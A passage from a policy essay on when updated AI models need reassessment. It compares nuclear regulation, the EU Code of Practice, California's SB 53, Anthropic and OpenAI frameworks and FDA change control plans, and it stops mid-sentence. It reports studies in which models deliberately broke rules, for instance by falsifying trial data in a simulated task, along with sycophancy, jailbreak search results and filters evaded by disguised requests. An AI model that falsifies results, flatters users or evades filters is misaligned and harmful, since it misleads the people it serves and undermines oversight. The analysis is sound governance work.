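The frozen-version rule would matter little if each new model behaved much like the last. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, compared nine models with their predecessors on the same 40 simulated work tasks. In one task, the model had to recruit at least 50 patients a day for a clinical trial, but only 30 were eligible. It could report the shortfall or falsify the laboratory results of 25 ineligible patients. One wording of each task ordered the model to reach the target,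 and the other only gave it an incentive to do so. Four AI models judged whether the tested model had deliberately broken the rules.

The rate of misconduct rose in four of the nine pairs and fell in five. These four show the range:

| Models | Older version | Newer version | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 and 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 and 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | Yes |
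| Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | No |

With 80 runs per model, the margins of error are wide, and only the increases for Grok and GPT were large enough to rule out chance. The other seven pairs do not show whether updates are usually safe or usually make models worse. Anyone who had relied on the older results for Grok or GPT would have seriously underestimated the newer model's misconduct.

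Comparing only the first and last versions can also hide a problem. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes a program that searched for prompts that would make Google's Gemma models produce harmful content. It succeeded in 19.0% of attempts on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. The search ran only three times per model, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Gemma 3 did worst every time. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found a similar pattern in code written by models from three Chinese developers. The code's security, relative to how well the code worked, was worst in the middle of three stages.

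The results also depend on the type of test. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested eight releases from four model families in two phases. Between the phases, the success rate of attacks on GPT models rose by 18% for prompts with images but fell by 4% for text-only prompts. A developer who repeated only the text tests would have reported an improvement.

Safety results can also change during the training of a single version. Latif and colleagues tested the intermediate stages of OLMo 3, which its developers had released. On one set of harmful requests, 35.4% of the original model's answers were unsafe. The figure fell to 4.8% after the model learned from example answers, but two further stages of training raised it to 9.8%. Safety tests at the earlier stage would therefore have found about half the finished model's rate of unsafe answers. The nuclear rule that every assessment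 result must come from the submitted version prevents this error.

Companies and individuals also change models after release by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of a particular task. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on two sets of about 14,600 ordinary questions and answers, none about safety. They then tested the models with 440 harmful requests. The share the models fulfilled rose substantially for every combination of model and data.

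They also repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that controls chance events such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the model from one seed fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests and the model from another fulfilled 82%. Two models made with the same recipe are therefore not the same version, so a developer has to identify a version by its weights.

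Fine-tuning does not always cause harm. After Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the model fulfilled fewer harmful requests, probably because OpenAI had added safeguards. *SafeTune* (2026) covers 16 combinations of model and subject, such as medicine or law, and found that the effect depended on both the model and the subject. It recommends measuring every version that goes into use, because the subject of the fine-tuning data alone does not predict the result.

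### The model is closer to the plant than to the code

Updating an AI model is more like installing a new emergency pump in a reactor than correcting a reactor code. A reactor code predicts how a separate plant will behave, so correcting the code does not change the plant's pipes or fuel. An AI model under test is itself the system that may do harm, so OpenAI's update to GPT-4o directly changed the answers people received.

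The reactor code corresponds to the test suite together with the reasoning from its results to a conclusion about real use. The suite includes the questions, simulated tasks, settings and method of judging the answers. For GPT-4o, this "code" wrongly predicted that the new version would serve users well.

AI developers have a great advantage over reactor engineers because they can test the real system. OpenAI could put any question to GPT-4o before release. This removes the problem of physical scale, but developers still have to reason from a limited set of tests to everything that users might do. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in any of Li and colleagues' 80 runs. But those runs covered only 40 different tasks, so its true failure rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 8.8%, at the 95% confidence level. Li and colleagues also warn that their results cannot be used to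 estimate how often models misbehave in real use.

The frozen-version rule therefore has to cover the test suite as well as the model. A change in the AI model that judges the answers can look like a change in the model under test. Suppose a developer updates both:

| Tested model | Judge | Answers rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 10% |
| Old | New | 6% |
| New | New | 9% |

Without the middle row, the new model appears slightly safer than the old one. The middle row shows that, by the new judge's standard, the unsafe share has risen by half. A plant owner who changes a pump and a code at the same time needs the same kind of intermediate calculation.

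Experiments show that the choice of judge can matter this much. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five datasets and gave them 1,840 harmful requests. Some models had learned to answer multiple-choice questions and replied to the harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, an AI model that classifies harmful text, rated many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Even for models that still wrote normal text, the conclusion about the effect of fine-tuning could depend on the judge and the set of requests.

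A new version of the same judge can also disagree with the old one. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied AI models that judge whether a document answers a search query. The judge using Llama 3.1 got wrong 6.7% of the judgements that the Llama 3 judge had got right. The study did not cover safety judges, but they could shift in the same way.

However, a frozen test suite goes out of date. For the Gemma models, attacks that worked on one generation succeeded against another only 1.4 to 7.9% of the time. A developer who only repeated old attacks would conclude that a new version was very safe, although a fresh search could still find many ways to break it. Similarly, the older fuel codes matched the old gas measurements but not the new temperature data.

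*RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running AI systems safely, therefore recommends testing each update on a permanent set of requests and on a fresh one. It also proposes a simple measure of change between consecutive versions,

*D* = Pr[*g*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) ≠ *g*<sub>new</sub>(*x*)],

where *x* is a request and *g* is the type of outcome, such as answering or refusing. *D* is the probability that the two versions treat a request differently. Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, the new version answers 30 that the old one refused and refuses 30 that the old one answered. The total number of refusals is the same, but *D* is 60/1,000, or 6%. As under the NRC's 50-degree rule, changes in opposite directions do not cancel. But *D* cannot detect a change in the content of an answer. If the old GPT-4o advised a user against a reckless plan and the new one praised it, both versions answered,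 and *D* would be zero.

### The case for freezing the model anyway

A defender of the frozen-version rule could reply that reviewers need consistent, traceable results whether a system predicts harm or can cause it. If a company cites tests from March for a model it changed in April, nobody can tell which results still hold. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that modify themselves, says that one way an update can undermine safety is through the loss of "deployment lineage", the record of what went into the running system. It also warns that merging separately tested additions to a model can invalidate the assumptions behind each test.

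This argument is a good reason to keep records. OpenAI could withdraw its update quickly because it still had the previous version, and a fuller record of the systems behind October's voting answers would have made those results easier to interpret. It is a much weaker reason to keep a version running. An analyst can add an allowance for an error in a frozen reactor code, and nobody is at greater risk while the review continues, but no such allowance can protect someone who is already getting harmful advice from a chatbot.

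OpenAI was therefore right to change the system prompt on Sunday night, even though this created a new configuration. A rule against any change before full retesting would have kept the flattering version in use longer, unless a regulator had approved such emergency changes in advance. Traceability requires only that the company record the new configuration and when it took effect, and not present earlier test results as results for the new configuration.

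## When an updated AI model must be assessed again

A record of each configuration shows what a developer changed and when, but someone still has to decide which changes call for a new assessment. For LOCA models, the NRC uses a threshold of 50 °F. The AI rules and company policies of late 2026 mostly use qualitative criteria. A model needs another assessment if it has changed "materially" or "substantially", or if it is "significantly" more capable, and the developer usually decides whether it meets these criteria.

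### The EU's Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed triggers for reassessment. The chapter helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories.

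The chapter covers "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and the manipulation of large populations. A developer must give the European AI Office a Model Report when it releases a model. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning.

The developer must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that this justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples:

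- One of the conditions listed in the report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave) or its affordances (such as the tools it can use) have changed materially, for instance through further post-training.
- People use the model in materially different ways, or have built it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
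- New developments, such as much better tests, suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

Several of these triggers can apply to a model that nobody has changed. The 50-degree rule lacks such triggers, which is partly why the fuel conductivity error lasted so long. It also makes sense to count incidents with similar models as triggers. After OpenAI disclosed an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

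An update requires a full assessment. The developer identifies the risks again, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they are not. As in the NRC's graded approach, the developer may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still applies. If the developer plans to release a change that triggers an update, it must finish the assessment and the report first. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish them.

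The developer normally sends the AI Office the updated report within five business days of completing it. It does not have to wait for the office's approval before releasing the model.

The Code also covers small changes. A developer must update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it is similar to a model already assessed.

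### Models similar to one already assessed

Suppose a company has fully assessed version 1.0 of a model and then trains version 1.1 to write more clearly. Samwald and colleagues let it treat version 1.1 as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, on three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new version could cause the harm.
- Version 1.1 scores no higher than version 1.0 on quick benchmarks for that risk. The company may disregard negligible differences, and minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
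- The company knows of no other difference between the versions that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

The company then reruns the quick benchmarks but does not need outside evaluators to test version 1.1 for that risk. If the conditions hold for every risk it has identified, it can also skip the six-monthly update. It still has to explain in the Model Report why version 1.1 qualifies.

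For such comparisons, the Code defines a "model" as a single version, much as the NRC does with a frozen code. But comparisons between successive versions can still miss a gradual change. Suppose version 1.0 scores 40% on a test of hacking skill, and the score rises by one percentage point with each of the next five versions. Each increase may be within the margin of error, yet version 1.5 scores five points higher than the version that the company fully assessed.

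The Code partly prevents this. The older model, called the safe reference model, must have completed the full assessment, so the company should compare version 1.5 with version 1.0. However, the Code does not specify whether a version that used the exemptions has "completed" the assessment. If such a version counts, the baseline can gradually rise.

A model released before the chapter was published in July 2025 can also serve as a reference, if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The NRC similarly allowed older evaluation models to remain in use after it issued Regulatory Guide 1.203. But the NRC had reviewed those models, whereas the AI Office need not have seen any report on an older AI model.

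### California's "substantially modified" models

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the California Department of Technology.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, an AI company's description of a model and its tests, can serve as the report.

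Each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new report. The section also leaves the choice of tests to the framework, so a developer whose framework requires little retesting has little to report. The section does not define "substantially modified", and it does not specify whether several small modifications can add up to a substantial one or which earlier version to compare with.

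The strength of the Californian approach is that anyone can read the framework and the reports, though developers may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details. Large developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about how well they follow their frameworks. If they make a material change to a framework, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

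There was no equivalent federal law in December 2026, but Congress was considering several bills on frontier AI. One was the FRONTIER Act, and a July version of it came from Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

### Anthropic's policy

When Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework, it explained that it uses the framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps its older safety policy as a separate, voluntary one. The voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has the more specific triggers. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8.

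Under this policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly deployed models, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already covered. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis in two cases:

- It publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed.
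- It determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated AI research. It then has 30 days.

For public models, only a significant increase in capability triggers a separate analysis. A new version that is no more capable but more willing to break rules would not require one, although the next Risk Report would cover it. The baseline for comparison can also move, because a system card counts as a public analysis. If Anthropic analyses the relevant risks in a system card for each small release, capability might grow gradually without any single release triggering a separate analysis. The regular Risk Reports are therefore important for catching gradual change.

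Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Both bodies must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

The public sees a redacted version of the report, and at least 200 employees see the full text. Outside review is required if the Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that readers need to judge the risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 version, calls "highly capable" a very high bar.

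Anthropic used to have a numerical trigger. From October 2024, it required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling both would reach the threshold.

The time limit was originally three months. Anthropic extended it because frequent assessments left its teams less time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. The current policy uses neither threshold.

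### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI uses one public document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with both the EU Code and SB 53. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, it lists grounds for updating a report that resemble those in the Code. But some of its wording is looser:

| | EU Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Quick tests between full assessments | Developers run them "continuously", at trigger points they have defined | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |
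| Every six months | Provide an updated report | "Determine whether to update" the report |
| No update needed if | Capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed" | Capabilities "have not materially changed" |

The last difference matters most. The Code requires a six-monthly update if a model's behaviour has changed even slightly, but under OpenAI's wording the company could decide that no update was necessary for a model that had become more deceptive without becoming more capable. OpenAI committed itself to the Code's wording by signing it, and it describes its public document as a summary, so its full European framework may be stricter.

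The document is also OpenAI's framework under the Californian law, but it does not define "substantially modified". Its closest statement is that OpenAI may run quick tests when it releases an updated model, to find out whether a new report is needed. Readers cannot tell which updates OpenAI would consider substantial.

Decisions on releases follow another document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). When OpenAI introduced that version, it said that a group of internal safety leaders recommends whether to deploy a model and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

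### The triggers side by side

| | What counts as a change | Who decides | What to redo | Do small changes add up? | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NRC's 50-degree rule** | Any change or error; significant above 50 °F | Company estimates the effect; NRC sets the schedule | Reanalysis or other action on that schedule | Yes, regardless of direction | NRC |
| **EU Code** | Anything that "materially" undermines the case for acceptable risk | Developer | Full assessment, reusing parts that still apply | Partly, through six-monthly updates | AI Office; public summary where necessary |
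| **California's SB 53** | A "substantially modified" model | Developer, by its own published criteria | Whatever its framework requires | Not specified | Public, with redactions |
| **Anthropic's policy** | A public model "significantly more capable" than those analysed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Analysis of the model's relevant risks | Partly, through reports every three to six months | Public, with redactions; full text for 200 or more staff |
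| **OpenAI's framework** | Material change in capabilities or risk | Leadership, advised by safety group | Systemic risk assessment | Partly, through a check every six months | AI Office; public system cards |

Under the NRC's rule, too, the company estimates the effect of a change, but it has to report a figure the NRC can check. If the company calculates 40 °F and NRC staff calculate 70 °F, they can look for the source of the difference. An AI developer that considers a change immaterial may not have to send anyone a figure.

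Nuclear companies also have to report insignificant changes. Among the AI regimes, only the EU Code has a similar requirement, which is that an updated Model Report must include a changelog. The AI Office can use it to see what the developer changed between reports and judge whether any change should have triggered an earlier update.

### The GPT-4o update under the new rules

OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, before any of these triggers applied. If the EU Code had covered it, the update would have fitted the example about propensities well, since further post-training had materially changed the model's behaviour. But without a test for sycophancy, OpenAI could have concluded in good faith that the updated model was similar to the previous version, because the Code's third condition concerns only *known* differences.

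It is also debatable whether flattery counts as a systemic risk. The Code's definition of harmful manipulation refers to "strategic distortion" of people's behaviour or beliefs, which does not describe a chatbot that agrees too readily. But developers must consider risks to public mental health when they compile their list.

The other triggers would have been even less likely to help. A Californian transparency report would have summarised tests for catastrophic risks, which did not include sycophancy. Anthropic's trigger would not have applied to an update that made the model more flattering but no more capable. Even the old threshold of a fourfold increase in effective compute would probably have missed the update, because OpenAI had adjusted the rewards in post-training rather than training a much larger model.

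The rules mainly address catastrophes, so it would be unfair to call this a failure of the rules. But the same weakness affects the risks they do address. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 deliberately broke rules much more often than GPT-5.1. A developer that retested only capabilities would not have measured that increase.

### Release frequency and review time

By OpenAI's own count, it released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks. At that rate, this is how many updates would have appeared during three of the NRC's reviews:

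| Method under review | Length of review | Updates at GPT-4o's rate |
|---|---|---|
| TerraPower's method for Natrium | 19 months | 8 |
| NuScale's first LOCA method | 38 months | 16 |
| Mitsubishi's small-break method | 70 months | 29 |

These were reviews of new methods, so changes to an approved model are a fairer comparison for AI updates. Even that process would be too slow, because reporting a significant change and scheduling the reanalysis can take 90 days, and the next version of GPT-4o would have appeared before then.

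AI developers can test much faster because they do not have to build a test facility. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. At that rate, a company could manage five updates a year, which would take at least 100 business days of testing, or about 40% of the working year. With weekly updates, it would have to start three more rounds of testing before finishing the first.

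A difficult result takes longer to settle. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). After more tests, it concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Reaching this firmer conclusion about one type of risk took 25 days. Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some of its training in the meantime, but pausing is much harder when millions of people already use the model.

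The standards also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and revised its threshold for automated AI research in two of them. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Frequent revisions can improve a policy. For example, one of Anthropic's changes gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. But if a developer revises a threshold between two versions of a model, readers need to know how both versions compare with the same threshold.

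### How much discretion developers should have

Fully reassessing every update would be wasteful. Many updates correct a minor fault or change the tone of a model's answers, and repeating months of testing for biological weapons risks would reveal little about such updates. Anthropic's experience with its three-month limit suggests that too many assessments can make each one worse. Requiring a full reassessment every time could also discourage developers from releasing safety fixes. The EU Code avoids that problem fairly well, because a change that only reduces risk does not undermine the case for the model's safety.

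Critics think the companies have kept too much freedom. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's 2025 framework generally omits how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". The same objection applies to reassessment. Outsiders have little to check if the developer defines "substantial", applies the definition and does not have to publish its reasons for deciding that an update doesn't qualify.

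Wording can also narrow a duty. Anthropic's proposed federal transparency rules would require new documentation when a developer adds "a substantial and new capability" to an existing model. A developer that weakened a model's safeguards without adding a capability would not trigger that requirement, though it might trigger California's.

A numerical threshold would limit this freedom, but it has to measure the right thing. Peak cladding temperature works because the safety limit applies to it directly. Effective compute is only a rough guide to capability, and a poor guide to behaviour. AI developers would need several thresholds, such as a maximum change in the rate of dangerous answers and another in the rate of deliberate rule-breaking, all measured against the last fully assessed version. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, as the 50 °F threshold is.

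The critics' case is strongest against California's law, which does not define when a model counts as modified and sets no regular date for reassessing one that the developer considers unmodified. Their case is weaker against the EU Code, because a developer that wrongly dismisses a series of small changes should still have to account for them within six months. That protection depends on the AI Office reading the changelogs and questioning claims that a model is "similarly safe". At Maine Yankee, the NRC was entitled to a plant-specific calculation but closed the item without receiving one.

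## Approving the update procedure instead of the version

A regulator does not have to review every new version of a product if it approves in advance which changes the developer may make and how the developer must test them. The NRC's draft condition on NuScale's code left room for this by allowing changes made through a process that the agency has specifically approved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has developed the idea in much more detail for AI through the predetermined change control plan. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical AI, explains that such plans are needed because regulators designed approval for a "frozen artifact", but some AI systems keep changing after release.

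### The legal basis

A manufacturer must normally make a new submission to the FDA before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining an AI model can be such a change. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to exempt changes that are consistent with a plan the FDA has already authorised. The agency had accepted a few such plans as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

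The FDA issued guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the same three-part structure. Like the NRC's regulatory guides, the guidance is not binding.

An authorised plan binds the manufacturer. The FDA reviews it together with the device, and the authorisation letter gives the plan's title and version number. In the December text, the FDA warns that departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under the Act, and that it may respond with seizure or an injunction. The NRC's conditions on RELAP5YA had a much weaker legal basis, because they appeared only in a safety evaluation.

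### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it. It also states how often updates will come, whether software or people will make them, and whether every device will receive the same updates. The FDA recommends that the manufacturer include only a limited number of specific changes that it can test. All of them must keep the device within its intended use.

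The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update for each change. The manufacturer fixes the acceptance criteria in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers. It compares each new version with the original device as well as with the latest version, so a series of small declines cannot go unnoticed. If a version fails, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release that version, unless it can trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

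In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the changes affect one another, and describes their cumulative effect. Changes that look beneficial separately can do harm together, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o.

### An update to Fibresolve

IMVARIA's Fibresolve software has gone through such an update. It analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised version 1, which used only the scan, together with a change control plan. For version 2, the developers added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

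Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 had to meet three limits:

- Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that it detects, had to be above 30%.
- Its specificity, the share of patients without the disease that it correctly rules out, had to be above 80%.
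- Neither figure could be more than 10 percentage points worse than for version 1.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

For the third limit, the confidence interval matters more than the difference itself. Both intervals lie well above −10, so version 2 passed. Version 2 detected 37 of the 83 patients instead of 34 and wrongly flagged 26 of the other 217 instead of 29, but chance could explain improvements this small.

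The plan required only that the update not be much worse, and its 10-point margin is generous for software that detects 41% of cases. A version with a true sensitivity of 35% would miss about one in seven of the patients that version 1 finds and still be within the limits, though IMVARIA would probably need a larger study to show that it was. An update can also pass without fixing a known weakness. Both versions detected only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung function was still well preserved.

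The 300 patients came from the study that had supported version 1. Reusing them makes the comparison fair, because both versions are tested on the same cases, but each reuse weakens the test. If a developer tries ten candidate versions on the same patients and keeps the best, part of that version's measured advantage will be luck. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, whose affiliations include IMVARIA, acknowledge that they did not do a new, independent validation.

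### Changes outside the plan

The FDA's guidance includes hypothetical devices that show where a plan stops:

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor for intensive care patients | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity kept within a set margin | A claim to predict a crisis before it begins |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
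| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for one group of patients | The same retraining, tested against a different standard of correctness from the one in the protocol |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs |

In the first example, the manufacturer retrains the model on more data, as planned, and finds that it can now predict a crisis. Nobody had foreseen this ability, so the protocol has no method for testing it. The manufacturer needs a new submission before it can add the ability to the device's stated uses, even though the old functions work as well as before. In the X-ray example, detecting collapsed lungs is outside the plan, although the software does it as accurately as it detects misplaced tubes.

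### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have used the option. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reported that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan, or 5.4%. Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024, and the consultancy Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* found them for 30 of 295 in 2025. Those two counts total 58, more than Eglovitch's 43 for all three years, so the researchers must have used different lists or definitions.

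The study with the lowest figure did not identify the reasons. One likely reason is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee when applying. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on a European Union proposal to introduce similar plans, notes that developers of innovative AI often cannot foresee such changes. The EU's AI Act already requires no new assessment for changes that a provider of high-risk AI has defined in advance. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

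### Safety cases that stay current

A product can also become less safe even if nobody updates it, for instance because hospitals start using it on different patients. *AEGIS*, a paper proposing a system for overseeing medical AI after release, argues that current rules provide no systematic response to such drift. The FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in accuracy, because such a decline is not a reportable event.

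Dynamic safety cases are meant to handle both this problem and updates. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers in other industries typically write one before a product enters service and rarely revise it. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues proposed partly automating the revision. They borrowed safety performance indicators from the self-driving car industry. These are measurements tied to particular claims in the argument, and if one crosses its threshold, the developer has to re-examine the claim. They demonstrated the approach on a template for arguing that a model's hacking abilities pose an acceptable risk.

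Suppose a developer argues that its chatbot adds little to the risk of cyberattacks, because:

1. the model cannot attack a well-defended network without expert help;
2. a filter stops at least 95% of requests for help with an attack;
3. the company closes accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter.

To monitor the second claim, testers send the chatbot 400 newly written harmful requests every week and count how many the filter misses. At release it misses 3%, or about 12 a week. The claim allows 5%, or 20, so the developer sets the alarm at 20.

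The count is 11 in the first week and 13 in the second. Then someone publishes a new way to disguise requests, the testers adopt it, and the count rises to 24. The model and the filter have not changed, but the second claim and the conclusion that depends on it are now open. The other two claims keep their support unless the investigation gives a reason to doubt them. The developer retrains the filter, tests it on fresh requests that use the disguise, and closes the claim only when the results support the 95% figure again. EMDAP deals with an inadequate code in much the same way.

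A higher alarm threshold causes fewer false alarms but detects fewer real increases. If the true miss rate stays at 3%, chance alone will produce a count of 20 or more in about 2% of weeks, or roughly one false alarm a year. If the true rate rises to exactly 5%, the count will reach 20 in only about half of the weeks. With a larger weekly sample, the developer could set the threshold between 3% and 5% and reduce both false alarms and undetected increases.

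Even a large sample does not help if the testers send the wrong requests. If the testers had not known about the new disguise, the count would have stayed near 12 while real attackers got through. The alarm is also of little use unless the developer has decided beforehand what to do while the claim is open, such as refusing all detailed questions about hacking except from vetted users.

The count also depends on who judges the answers, and a new version of an AI judge could set off a false alarm or hide a real problem. Change control plans can have the same weakness. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on these plans sets no validation thresholds for AI judges. It proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update selected by an AI judge.

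### Whether a plan could cover a general-purpose model

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes, calls the change control plan "the standout" of the FDA's system because it defines the limits of acceptable change instead of requiring review of every modification. Those limits are much harder to define for a general-purpose model than for a medical device.

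Fibresolve has one stated use, and for 94.7% of the patients in its study, doctors had examined lung tissue to support the diagnosis. The FDA and IMVARIA could therefore agree in advance on what counted as an error and how many errors were tolerable. People use ChatGPT for many purposes, and no laboratory test can establish whether an answer was too flattering. A developer could set error limits for some narrow tasks, but those limits would not cover everything the model does.

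New abilities are a harder problem. In the FDA's patient monitor example, the manufacturer needed a new submission because it wanted to claim the new ability. Users of a general-purpose model will find and use its new abilities whether or not the developer advertises them, so the developer would need to test for abilities that nobody had listed. A precise plan would therefore exclude most major updates, and loosening it to "improve reasoning" would permit almost anything.

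The FDA faces a version of this problem with medical products built on general-purpose models. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, suggests evaluating the finished device rather than the underlying model. The FDA describes the paper as neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the manufacturer would test the device on up to ten kinds of competence, such as recognising an emergency and refusing requests outside its purpose. The manufacturer could repeat the tests after a modification, perhaps under a change control plan.

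Approving the update procedure could work where the manufacturer has limited what the model is used for. In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a product in which a language model handles the conversation around a fixed medical protocol, under a clinician's supervision. But the company that supplies the underlying model may update it without the manufacturer's involvement, and a manufacturer cannot apply that procedure to a change it does not know about. The FDA has asked for ideas on how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, including through contracts and technical controls.

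In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) objects that the paper leaves out a more basic question, which is how manufacturers should write design requirements when a device's outputs vary so much. Acceptance criteria come from those requirements. The objection applies even more strongly to a model with no stated medical use.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports this, arguing that a study before release measures only one version and that monitoring catches failures no such study could predict. Lenz notes that the agency has been reluctant to make this trade. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how many people a failure can reach and whether the harm is reversible. Monitoring would have detected the flattering version of GPT-4o only after people had begun to use it, and if a model could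 help someone make a biological weapon, even one undetected failure could be too many.

Pre-approval also requires someone who can refuse. The FDA can reject a plan or authorise the device without the plan. Under the EU's Code of Practice, an AI developer can release a model without waiting for the AI Office's approval. A plan approved only by its developer would differ little from the safety frameworks that companies already publish.

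### Plans for narrow updates

A supporter of pre-approval could reply that a plan need not cover the whole model. The FDA itself wants only a few specific changes in each plan. An AI developer could seek approval for updates to its safeguards and leave new model weights to a full assessment. A plan for the cyberattack filter might look like this:

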